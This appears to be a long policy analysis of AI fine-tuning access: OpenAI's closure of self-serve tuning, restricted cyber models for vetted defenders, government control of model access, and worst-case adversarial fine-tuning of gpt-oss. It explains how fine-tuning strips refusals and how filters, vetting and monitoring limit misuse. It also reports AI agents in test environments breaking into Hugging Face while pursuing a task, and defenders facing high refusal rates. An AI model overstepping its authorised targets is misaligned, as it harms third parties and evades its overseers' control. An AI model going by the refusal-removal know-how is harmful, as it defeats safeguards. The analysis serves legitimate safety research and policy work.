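OpenAI may have closed the service to keep customers on its own tools, but the evidence is mixed. It steers Agent Builder users towards its own development kit or agents inside ChatGPT. But it tells customers with reusable prompts to move the text into their own code, which makes it easier to switch to a competitor. Fine-tuning also made it harder to leave, because OpenAI keeps the weights and a customer who leaves has to train again elsewhere. Closing the service therefore seems a poor way to keep customers, and the user who suspected cost-saving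 complained that it hurt the main appeal of OpenAI's services.

### Developers who think prompts and tools are enough

Rinat Abdullin, founder of the AI consultancy BitGN, accepted that fine-tuning works. Sawers quotes Abdullin as saying it is nevertheless too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users, compared with giving a frontier model the right context, good tools and quality checks.

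Arize's *The end of fine-tuning* argues that the market has split in two. Most teams now improve the harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompts and tools and checks its work, while a small group trains models more than ever. One of Arize's examples is the coding tool Cursor, which handles more than 400 million autocomplete requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. It can collect data on a new version and train on it within two hours. Cursor reported that this led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. An insurer with 10,000 letters a day has far too little data to do anything similar.

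Arize sells tools for testing and monitoring AI systems, so it gains if developers spend their effort there. Regardless of that interest, its best argument is that developers can keep using a good harness after the underlying model is retired, whereas they lose any tuned version of that model, as OpenAI's customers are now finding out. Arize is less convincing about customers with one fixed task and a few thousand good examples. It says better models have largely removed the need to tune for format, tone and style, but it gives no before-and-after scores on such tasks.

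Sawers also presents the closure as fulfilling the advice of Jeremy Howard, who helped develop the modern method of fine-tuning and said in 2023 that nobody seemed to know how to do it properly. But Howard recommended replacing fine-tuning with continued pre-training, a deeper form of training on more data, and OpenAI didn't offer its self-serve customers that replacement.

### Developers who fear losing control

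Other developers were angry about money they had already spent. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer with fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the investment would be wasted once OpenAI retired the base model. Another developer replied that customers could expect six months' warning, but OpenAI gave them three. The second developer also complained that OpenAI's prices had risen in 2026 and that its products no longer left room for machine learning experiments.

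The blog post *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* raises a longer-term worry about dependence on one supplier. AI companies increasingly train their models to work inside the companies' own harnesses, which can create habits that make the models awkward to use in other harnesses. The post cites a developer who was struggling to get a GPT model to work properly in an open-source harness. Customers could use fine-tuning to train out such habits. The post argues that without it, frontier models will become more like appliances, and that many companies will accept this in return for reliability.

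The worry is reasonable, but OpenAI's service had been of little help with this problem for some time. It never offered GPT-5.5 for fine-tuning, so customers could not use it to correct that model's habits.

Customers who wanted to keep tuning also had fewer alternatives than some coverage suggested. On 20 May, Sawers named Claude on Amazon Bedrock as one, but in March AWS had stopped accepting new jobs for the only tunable Claude model. Google still sold tuning for some Gemini models, and open-weight models remained available to anyone able to run them or pay for a host.

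### Lower risk without a safety decision

Whatever OpenAI's motives, the closure makes its models somewhat harder to misuse, because unvetted customers can no longer use OpenAI's servers to train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. By the reasoning in a 2024 Stanford HAI brief, ending the service moves the risk of OpenAI's models back towards that of fully closed models.

The closure probably reduces the risk of misuse only slightly. The models customers could fine-tune were at least a year old and much less capable than the best current ones, and someone who wants a model without refusals can start from an open-weight one. Closing a service that offered GPT-5.5 would have reduced the risk more.

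The closure also limits safety research. Since May, newcomers have been unable to use the self-serve platform for work like the discovery of emergent misalignment or the auditing study by Egler and colleagues.

The closure can't be taken as a judgement by OpenAI that self-serve tuning is too dangerous, because a commercial explanation fits the evidence so well. If OpenAI had made that judgement, it might have published tests of what tuned models could do, or closed access to its stronger models while keeping the weaker ones open. If OpenAI closed the service because demand fell, it could reopen it if demand returned. When it announced the closure, it set no safety condition for reopening.

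## Restricted versions that the developer prepares for approved customers

In April 2026, about three weeks before announcing that it was closing self-serve fine-tuning, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, its own fine-tuned version of GPT-5.4. The model refused fewer requests about hacking, and only security professionals whom OpenAI had vetted could use it. Anthropic and Google also offer less restricted versions of their strongest models to approved security teams.

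These teams need such versions because testing a server's defences can mean breaking into it. General models often refuse to help with that, or a filter blocks the request. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates. A security firm could try to use a fine-tuning service to remove the refusals, but that job would look much like an attacker's to the host.

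### Looser filters and further training

OpenAI released four cyber models in 2026, the first three in April, June and August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model*) and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November.

OpenAI trained these models further as well as loosening their limits. 9to5Mac quotes the company as saying it was "fine-tuning" its models for defensive security work, starting with GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the newest model as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws. According to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), OpenAI built it from GPT-6 Astra, the general model it had launched in September.

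OpenAI also loosens limits without further training. Its security programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, gives approved users general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual filters on security requests. Daybreak Red, for work such as simulated attacks, adds the cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version answered a set of advanced security requests, such as ways to get around a login system.

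| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised the rate by half a percentage point, and further training raised it by another 93 percentage points. Without the filters, nearly all the model's resistance to requests like these came from its weights, which fine-tuning changes. OpenAI chose advanced requests, so these figures probably understate how much Daybreak Blue helps with routine defensive work.

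OpenAI did not report how often GPT-5.6-Cyber's answers would get past the standard filters. That figure would help anyone deciding whether to sell fine-tuning, because it would show how well filters work once a model has stopped refusing.

The further training changed the model's skills much less clearly. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks on one benchmark, ExploitGym. It did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. On a harder test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol did best under the standard step limit.

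The results for GPT-6 Cyber are similar. OpenAI says it beats Astra on most cyber tasks, but Riley reports that Irregular, an outside security lab, found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks, so customers may mainly be getting a model that agrees to help.

A restricted version can still be very useful. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. An attacker with an ordinary account on a machine could use such a flaw to take full control of it, so OpenAI has good reason to restrict the model.

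### Training a limit in

A developer that makes the special version itself can also train new limits into it. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. The break-in did not involve customer misuse, so vetting customers could not have prevented it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorised.

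To test this, OpenAI gave the model a difficult task in an environment with services that were easy to break into but off limits. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked one of them in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%, and in none once OpenAI added its safety instructions. Riley does not give the number of runs. A rate of 0.07% could mean a single violation in about 1,400 runs, in which case the drop to zero would be weak evidence that the instructions helped. The improvement over the older model is far too large to dismiss as chance, though OpenAI ran the test itself.

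Few customers would have built a test like this for a model they had tuned themselves.

### What OpenAI asks of applicants

OpenAI sets out in its current guide to Daybreak which models each tier unlocks. Four of them show the pattern:

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
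| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, but only organisations can apply for Red. An administrator must submit an organisation's application. OpenAI may ask applicants for evidence of their identity and a description of their security skills and planned defensive work. It also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and it warns that buying its services does not guarantee approval.

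Approved users must also protect their access. OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys since September. Organisations in Red must use single sign-on and enforce multi-factor authentication, according to *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a listing in the software directory TrustList. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI checks the organisation's security setup before it switches the model on. By default, it accepts automated requests only from approved network addresses, so a thief with a stolen API key would also need to get into the customer's network.

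The reduced refusals are off by default, and an organisation has to enable them for particular staff or projects. Customers may test only systems that they own or have permission to test. They may not resell access or use the model in a product for their own customers, although OpenAI has a separate partner programme for external work. They also can't adapt the model further. *Daybreak Red*, OpenAI's developer page for what was then GPT-5.6-Cyber, lists fine-tuning as unsupported.

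### Claude Mythos

Anthropic began with the restricted model and made the public one from it. In April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this ability to the model's strong coding and reasoning. Through the programme of the same name, Anthropic gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

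The aim was to let these organisations fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic held back a general release because, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It then released Claude Fable 5, which made the model widely available but blocked security work that could also help an attacker.

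The current pair works in the same way. According to AWS (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 share one underlying model, but Mythos "retained" its full abilities in hacking and biology. Customers can buy Fable 5.1 freely, while access to Mythos 5.1 is limited.

The technical difference between them is less clear. Anthropic offers approved customers "reduced blocking classifiers" (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). These classifiers are filters that run alongside the model, so much of the difference may lie outside the weights. But "retained" could also mean that Anthropic trained some abilities or some willingness out of Fable.

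If filters account for most of the difference between the public and restricted versions, a customer who fine-tuned Fable would still face them. If trained refusals account for most of it, as they seem to in OpenAI's comparison, fine-tuning could turn the public model into something close to the restricted one.

### The conditions for using Mythos

Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for Mythos 5.1 through three tiers of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, all of which also cover Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The tier names and conditions below come from *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum.

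Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malware, and individual researchers can apply. Red Team Access covers simulated attacks and is only for organisations. The third tier, Specialized Access, includes the existing Glasswing members. In higher tiers Anthropic blocks less but asks for more proof of identity and tighter security. All participants must let Anthropic retain data. Defense Access users must also adopt phishing-resistant login methods and stop using API keys (the passwords that let software call the model) by 15 December.

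Before October, only some vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so the new tiers widened access considerably.

Anthropic also lets customers benefit from the model's abilities without interacting with it directly. Since August, business customers have been able to use Claude Security, a tool in which Mythos 5 scans their own code and returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Security companies are building the model into their products in a similar way. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access, because they can try to steer the model towards harm. A customer who only receives patches can't ask the model for an attack. This arrangement suits a hospital that wants secure software, but a professional security tester would find it too narrow.

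There is much less provision for biology. AWS says that Mythos 5.1 also keeps its abilities for biology research, but Anthropic presents the three tiers as a programme for security professionals. It is unclear how a laboratory would apply or what it would have to show. The argument for the security programmes also applies poorly to biology, because a defender who finds a software flaw can often fix it within weeks, whereas knowing how a dangerous virus works does not provide a vaccine.

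### June 2026: the government chooses

For two weeks in June 2026, the US government had more control than Anthropic over who could use the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Days after unveiling them, Anthropic took them offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. It presumably withdrew them from everyone because it could not check each user's nationality.

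On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that only about 20 customers, all approved by the Trump administration, could use it, and that OpenAI had not named them. OpenAI described them more mildly, as a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had "shared with the government". That wording does not make clear whether officials picked the customers or only declined to object to OpenAI's list.

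Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government would let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies. Fable 5 stayed offline, even though Anthropic had presented it as the safer version. This makes some sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than Fable's filters.

The restriction on OpenAI was brief. The company had called it temporary and said such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which accompanied the wider launch, is dated 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began. By 1 September, Anthropic had a successor to Fable 5 on general sale. It was still working with the government to decide who should get Mythos through Glasswing, with a focus on organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

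Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had co-written an AI bill, objected that appointees were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, disputed the factual basis for the action against Fable. After reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research on the model, Stamos found no risks beyond those already posed by other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. Stamos also works for an AI security company, but comparing a model with those already available is a fair way to test marginal risk, and the government's critics were entitled to an answer.

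A government has reasons to be involved. It may know which companies foreign spies have penetrated, and it has to deal with the consequences if an attack shuts down a power grid. A developer also has a commercial interest in approving customers.

But a refusal by the government has wider effects than one by a developer. A security firm that OpenAI turns down can apply to Anthropic or Google. If the government keeps the firm off every developer's list, it has no comparable American model to use. The firm would also know less about what to fix, because OpenAI at least publishes the factors it considers, whereas the 20 approved customers were chosen in private talks.

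### Compared with customer fine-tuning

The clearest advantage of a version prepared by the developer is that it is easier to test. OpenAI could build a special test for GPT-6 Cyber and have Irregular examine it because there was only one model to examine. It could not do that for the hundreds of thousands of models that customers trained on its old service. But a developer can still release a single version before reporting fully on its safety, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber, promising a fuller safety report later.

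A shared version also makes leaked access more dangerous, because anyone who steals a Daybreak Red login gets a model that OpenAI has already made skilled and compliant. To misuse a fine-tuning service, an attacker has to do the training, get past the checks and hope that the model still works well afterwards.

The approach doesn't help customers whose needs are unique to them, such as the insurer with its thirty codes. Even an approved security firm can't train GPT-5.6-Cyber on its private records of past break-ins, though it can put some of them in a prompt if its clients allow that. The custom model that OpenAI trained for Harvey on US case law is an intermediate case, because lawyers at many firms could use the same specialist knowledge. It also needed little of this vetting, since training a model on more Delaware law doesn't make it much more dangerous.

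Restricted versions and customer fine-tuning could support each other. Security firms used to have a good reason to train models to stop refusing hacking requests. Now they can apply for a version without those refusals, so a host can treat any tuning job that weakens them as a fault or a warning sign, and block it without denying honest firms what they need.

The cyber models also show the risk of letting customers tune a host's best model. OpenAI puts Astra and GPT-6 Cyber in the same top category for hacking ability, and Irregular found their skills broadly similar. Anyone can use Astra with its safeguards on. If anyone could also tune it, a customer who removed its refusals might end up with something close to the model that OpenAI reserves for organisations it has vetted twice. OpenAI's filters and monitoring would still be an obstacle, but its August comparison doesn't include a figure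 for how well they would work.

Restricted versions are safer, but they give the developer more power. OpenAI and Anthropic decide who counts as a defender and what work is legitimate, and OpenAI can retire a version its customers rely on, as it will with GPT-5.5-Cyber in February 2027. Both companies also sell security tools, so some of the firms applying for their best models are competitors.

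## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning test before releasing gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). The larger model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip. Because OpenAI can't control what people do with downloaded copies, it simulated an attack before the release by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as it could make it, and then published its findings.

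Developers had usually tested open-weight models by counting how often they refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. They asked instead how capable a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss.

### The imagined attacker

OpenAI assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own best internal training methods, which few real attackers could match.

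Cost alone might not stop such an attacker from building a model, though. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which is within the imagined budget. The assumption therefore depends mostly on attackers lacking expertise and data.

The test also did not cover cases where a legitimate company accidentally helps people who want to misuse the model. METR (2025), an AI evaluation organisation that reviewed the method, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights.

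OpenAI trained one version of gpt-oss only to stop refusing requests, and others to also be better at biology or hacking. It easily reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model could keep its general abilities.

### What counted as too dangerous

OpenAI's safety framework tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and improving AI itself. OpenAI did no adversarial training for the third, because gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

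The framework's "High" level in biology means a model could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. For hacking, Wallace and colleagues expected most of the catastrophic harm to come from skilled attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks and work on a larger scale.

No single test score corresponds to High, so OpenAI relied heavily on comparisons. It mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a strong closed model that it had rated below High. For biology, it used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the ordinary version. It also compared gpt-oss with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

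### Biology

OpenAI ran four main biology tests on the tuned model.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about creating a biological threat | Lower | Above their baseline of 20% |
| Obscure practical laboratory knowledge | One point higher | Above a strong individual (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) |
| Fixing mistakes in published lab procedures | Lower | Below their baseline of 54% |
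| Fixing mistakes in unpublished lab procedures | Lower | Below their baseline of 36.4% |

Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss. In the model card, which covers the released version, o3 also leads on laboratory knowledge.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

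The tuned gpt-oss passed narrowly. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold because it had beaten the expert baselines in three of four earlier biology tests. The tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 or somewhat worse, and some of the tests had margins of error several points wide. Much of the reassurance came from the human experts' lead at finding mistakes in lab procedures.

### Hacking

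Extra training helped much less with hacking. On professional-level competition problems, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program, the tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. Its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five attacks on simulated networks unaided. The paper implies that some models succeeded when OpenAI gave them hints, but the model card reports that none did.

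The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so training away refusals could not raise its score. Most of its failures came from mismanaging time limits, using its tools badly and giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge.

An attacker can also just keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect with the formula

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where *P(k)* is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt, and *α* reflects how much each new attempt differs from earlier ones. Suppose *p* is 20%. If the attempts are independent, *α* is 1 and twelve attempts succeed 93% of the time. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and *α* is 0.5, twelve attempts succeed only 54% of the time.

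OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to reach a 75% success rate on the professional set of hacking problems. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching a private copy of software for flaws, and they will become cheaper as computing costs fall. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

### From the scores to the release

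OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the tuned model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also examined how much biological risk the release would add beyond existing open-weight models. On most of the tests, at least one of those models scored close to gpt-oss, so OpenAI judged that the release would add little. Wallace and colleagues write that these results "contributed to our decision to release the model". They do not say what OpenAI would have done if the tuned model had reached High.

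OpenAI tuned only its own model, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get out of the other open models, which makes the conclusion of the comparison safer. The one clear exception to the pattern was the unpublished lab procedures, on which gpt-oss beat all three rivals by a statistically significant margin, even before the adversarial tuning.

OpenAI's case that gpt-oss added little would have been weaker a few weeks earlier, because Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while the company was testing. SecureBio had compared the tuned gpt-oss only with DeepSeek R1 and found it generally stronger. OpenAI's own follow-up later found the two newer models competitive with the tuned gpt-oss.

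A developer that only compares each release with the best existing open model can approve many small increases in danger that add up to a large one. If each release is allowed to score three points above the best open model, ten releases can raise the score by thirty. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also judging the absolute danger, as OpenAI did with its High threshold.

### What the reviewers asked for

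METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed a draft of OpenAI's research and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. It added the test on unpublished lab procedures, whose answers the model could not have found online. It also trained the model on material closer to the procedure-fixing test and separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by inability.

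OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations:

- A reviewer wanted every test to let the model make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little more from running it everywhere.
- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to stop using the test on published lab procedures in its threshold decisions, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.
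- A reviewer wanted to know how much an attacker could gain by using a closed model for most questions and gpt-oss for those the closed model refused. OpenAI replied that its closed models already answered nearly all the test questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

The last refusal is reasonable, but it exposes a weakness in the tests. Most of the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, which is why closed models answered them. A real attacker would also ask questions that closed models refuse, and gpt-oss might add more help with those than these tests could show.

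OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR counts eight as implemented and considers an urgent one, on clear criteria for High, only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but would not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders who check the scores therefore can't tell whether they should have counted as High.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to let OpenAI approve its public account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft and the final paper from that account, though METR says its conclusions did not change. Even so, the reviewers got OpenAI to improve the test while the result could still affect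 the release.

### What a failed attempt proves

Let *T* be the dangerous ability that OpenAI got out of gpt-oss, *H* the High threshold, and *A(t)* the most that anyone could get out of the model at a later time *t*. Then

T ≤ A(t)

because what OpenAI managed is possible. If *T* had reached *H*, the test would have proved that the model could become dangerous. A result below *H* leaves open where *A(t)* is. *A(t)* can rise as methods improve, and it can't fall, because the old methods still work.

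The result is still good evidence about the risk in the months after release. OpenAI had better tools than almost any attacker and knew the model better than anyone. Since it could not raise the model to High capability, an ordinary criminal was unlikely to do so soon afterwards.

The test is weaker evidence about later years. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and incomplete, and that their model worked with simple tools. More elaborate software around the model might correct some of the faults that held it back at hacking, such as giving up too early. More computing power during testing may also help. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute study which found that AI models succeed at more hacking tasks when testers use more of it. OpenAI found no such gain in biology when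 it had the model answer repeatedly and took the most common answer.

OpenAI had also tried to keep some dangerous knowledge out of gpt-oss by filtering its training data. If this worked, it would be harder to undo than refusals, since an attacker can't unlock knowledge the model never learned. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as the closed o4-mini, whose training data included about twice as much from several biology sources. Casper and colleagues contrast this with other studies in which filtering greatly reduced such knowledge, and suggest that how the filtering is done matters. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers may be able to recover filtered abilities in specialised biology models by fine-tuning them.

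A single professional team could strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who could never have done it themselves, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. OpenAI could not recall downloaded copies if a new method took gpt-oss past High, so it needed a wider margin for error than a company that can withdraw a hosted model.

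By late 2026, an attacker would have little reason to choose gpt-oss. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the dangerous tasks in the evaluation, so an attacker might not need to remove any refusals. Amazon (2026) reports that its open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, beats GPT-5.5 on Amazon's own software engineering tests. Because these stronger open models exist, any mistake about gpt-oss would do less harm today, and the next release can more easily pass a comparison with existing open models.

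### The same test for closed models

OpenAI first tried its method on o4-mini, a closed model that verified customers could fine-tune from May 2025. The draft that METR received included early results from a maliciously tuned version. Neither METR nor OpenAI says whether that test came before the fine-tuning launch or influenced it. The published paper includes a version of o4-mini without refusals, but only to study the effect of filtering data.

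OpenAI also makes and tests non-refusing versions of other closed models. These tests cover part of the worst case, but they don't show how much more dangerous specialist training could make a model. No developer appears to have published a full worst-case test before letting customers fine-tune a closed model.

Such a test would suit a hosted fine-tuning service well, because the provider needs to make only one determined attempt to make the base model dangerous, however many customers it has. If its best researchers fail with full access to the weights, an insurer uploading sorted letters as training data is very unlikely to succeed by accident. The provider could then offer self-serve tuning with fairly light checks. It could also repeat the test as methods improved and close the service if an attempt succeeded, whereas OpenAI can't withdraw the gpt-oss weights it has released.

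The test may be less useful for the most capable models because its result is predictable. OpenAI has treated some of its models as High in biology since ChatGPT agent in July 2025. An attacker who could fine-tune such a model would only need to remove its refusals, not make it better at biology, and gpt-oss lost nearly all of its refusals without losing its general abilities. A provider that wanted to let customers fine-tune such a model would have to rely on vetting, filters and monitoring, and would need to test those instead.

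### Tests in 2026

The clearest successor to OpenAI's test came from Thinking Machines Lab, which released the open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026 and a smaller version later. The lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, work by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case abilities. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that already posed by existing open-weight models.

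Thinking Machines disclosed less about its tests of Inkling than OpenAI did about gpt-oss. *Thinking Machines' Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions that the company used versions with their refusals suppressed to estimate hidden abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The card gives no scores for these versions and mentions no extra training to make them better at dangerous work. If the company only suppressed refusals, it ran the easier half of OpenAI's test. That may have been enough for a model well behind the best closed models, but it is weaker evidence of what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

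Thinking Machines also sells hosted fine-tuning through Tinker, and it offered Inkling there. This is the closest published case to a developer testing a fine-tuned model before selling fine-tuning, although anyone could also download Inkling. Thinking Machines regards hosted fine-tuning as a possible stage between ordinary access and open weights. A developer could use that stage to see what people do with a fine-tuned model before releasing the weights, which it can't undo.

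The Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first gave vetted security partners controlled access, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. In a framework that Z.AI helped write, Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. They describe the GLM-5.3 release without mentioning whether Z.AI took that step.

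Governments may be running such tests privately. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up voluntary pre-release reviews and a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, according to CTC Sentinel (2026). It is unclear whether the agencies will fine-tune models before measuring them. If they do, they would have to decide how much effort to put into the fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers still don't know how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

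## How company safety frameworks count fine-tuning

A worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss helps only if the developer has decided what to do about a bad result. Developers set out these decisions in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

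OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats opening a fine-tuning service as a possible reason to reassess a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) warned that such a service might make it impossible for a model to pass the company's safeguard tests. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July 2026 version does not mention fine-tuning.

### What a model can do and what it will do

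If a developer asks a new model for help with a biological weapon and gets nothing useful, the model may lack the necessary knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and refuse. A customer who can fine-tune the model may be able to remove the refusal, so the developer needs to find out which it is.

When developers measure a model's abilities, they can fine-tune it to remove refusals, as OpenAI did in its test of gpt-oss. This is worth doing even if no customer will ever fine-tune the model, because a clever prompt might also get past the refusals.

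When a developer tests safeguards, it assumes that the model could help with a harmful task and checks whether a real user could get that help. Fine-tuning is one possible attack, and it matters only if users have access to it. A developer can therefore measure a strong model's abilities carefully, without refusals, and still release it with safeguards that would fail against a customer who can fine-tune it.

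OpenAI used to judge safeguards partly by repeating its ability tests on the model with the safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed. This blurred the distinction between ability and willingness, because a low score could mean that the model was unable to help or that it refused.

Microsoft's framework, as quoted by METR, similarly places a model at the "low" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it doesn't respond to questions about attacks or responds only with public information. Taken alone, this wording would give a model that can provide dangerous information but always refuses the same rating as one that can't provide it. But METR also lists Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta among the companies that intend their tests to bring out a model's full abilities, so Microsoft may well remove refusals before testing. Google DeepMind's wording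 is less open to this reading because the company defines its danger levels by the risk a model may pose "absent mitigation measures".

### The provisions compared

The table compares version 2 of OpenAI's framework (dated 15 April 2025) with versions 2.2 (effective 14 May 2025) and 3.4 (effective 8 July 2026) of Anthropic's. It leaves out the companies' separate documents on legal compliance, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework.

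| Question | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must tests of dangerous abilities include fine-tuning? | Yes, if OpenAI will release the weights; silent on hosted tuning | Yes, at least basic fine-tuning | Silent |
| Must safeguards hold against users who can fine-tune? | Silent on tuning, but safeguards must cover all plausible known routes to severe harm | Yes, for models that need the stricter safeguards | Silent |
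| Does offering fine-tuning later require a new assessment? | Yes, if the earlier reports no longer apply | Names no such trigger, but tests leave a margin for later tuning | Silent |
| May access vary between users? | Yes, including access to fine-tuning | Yes, for trusted users; silent on access to tuning | Yes, for trusted users; silent on access to tuning |
| Do rivals' models affect what the company requires? | Yes, under strict conditions | Yes, safeguard tests count only help beyond what other tools offer | Yes, with extra disclosure and sometimes extra approval |

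OpenAI wants its capability tests to approximate the most an attacker could get from the released model. Testers use the strongest settings, the best supporting software and a version that almost never refuses, and they adapt their methods to the access users will have. OpenAI gives the example of fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights. The same reasoning should apply to hosted fine-tuning, since those customers can also train the model, although their data must pass OpenAI's checks.

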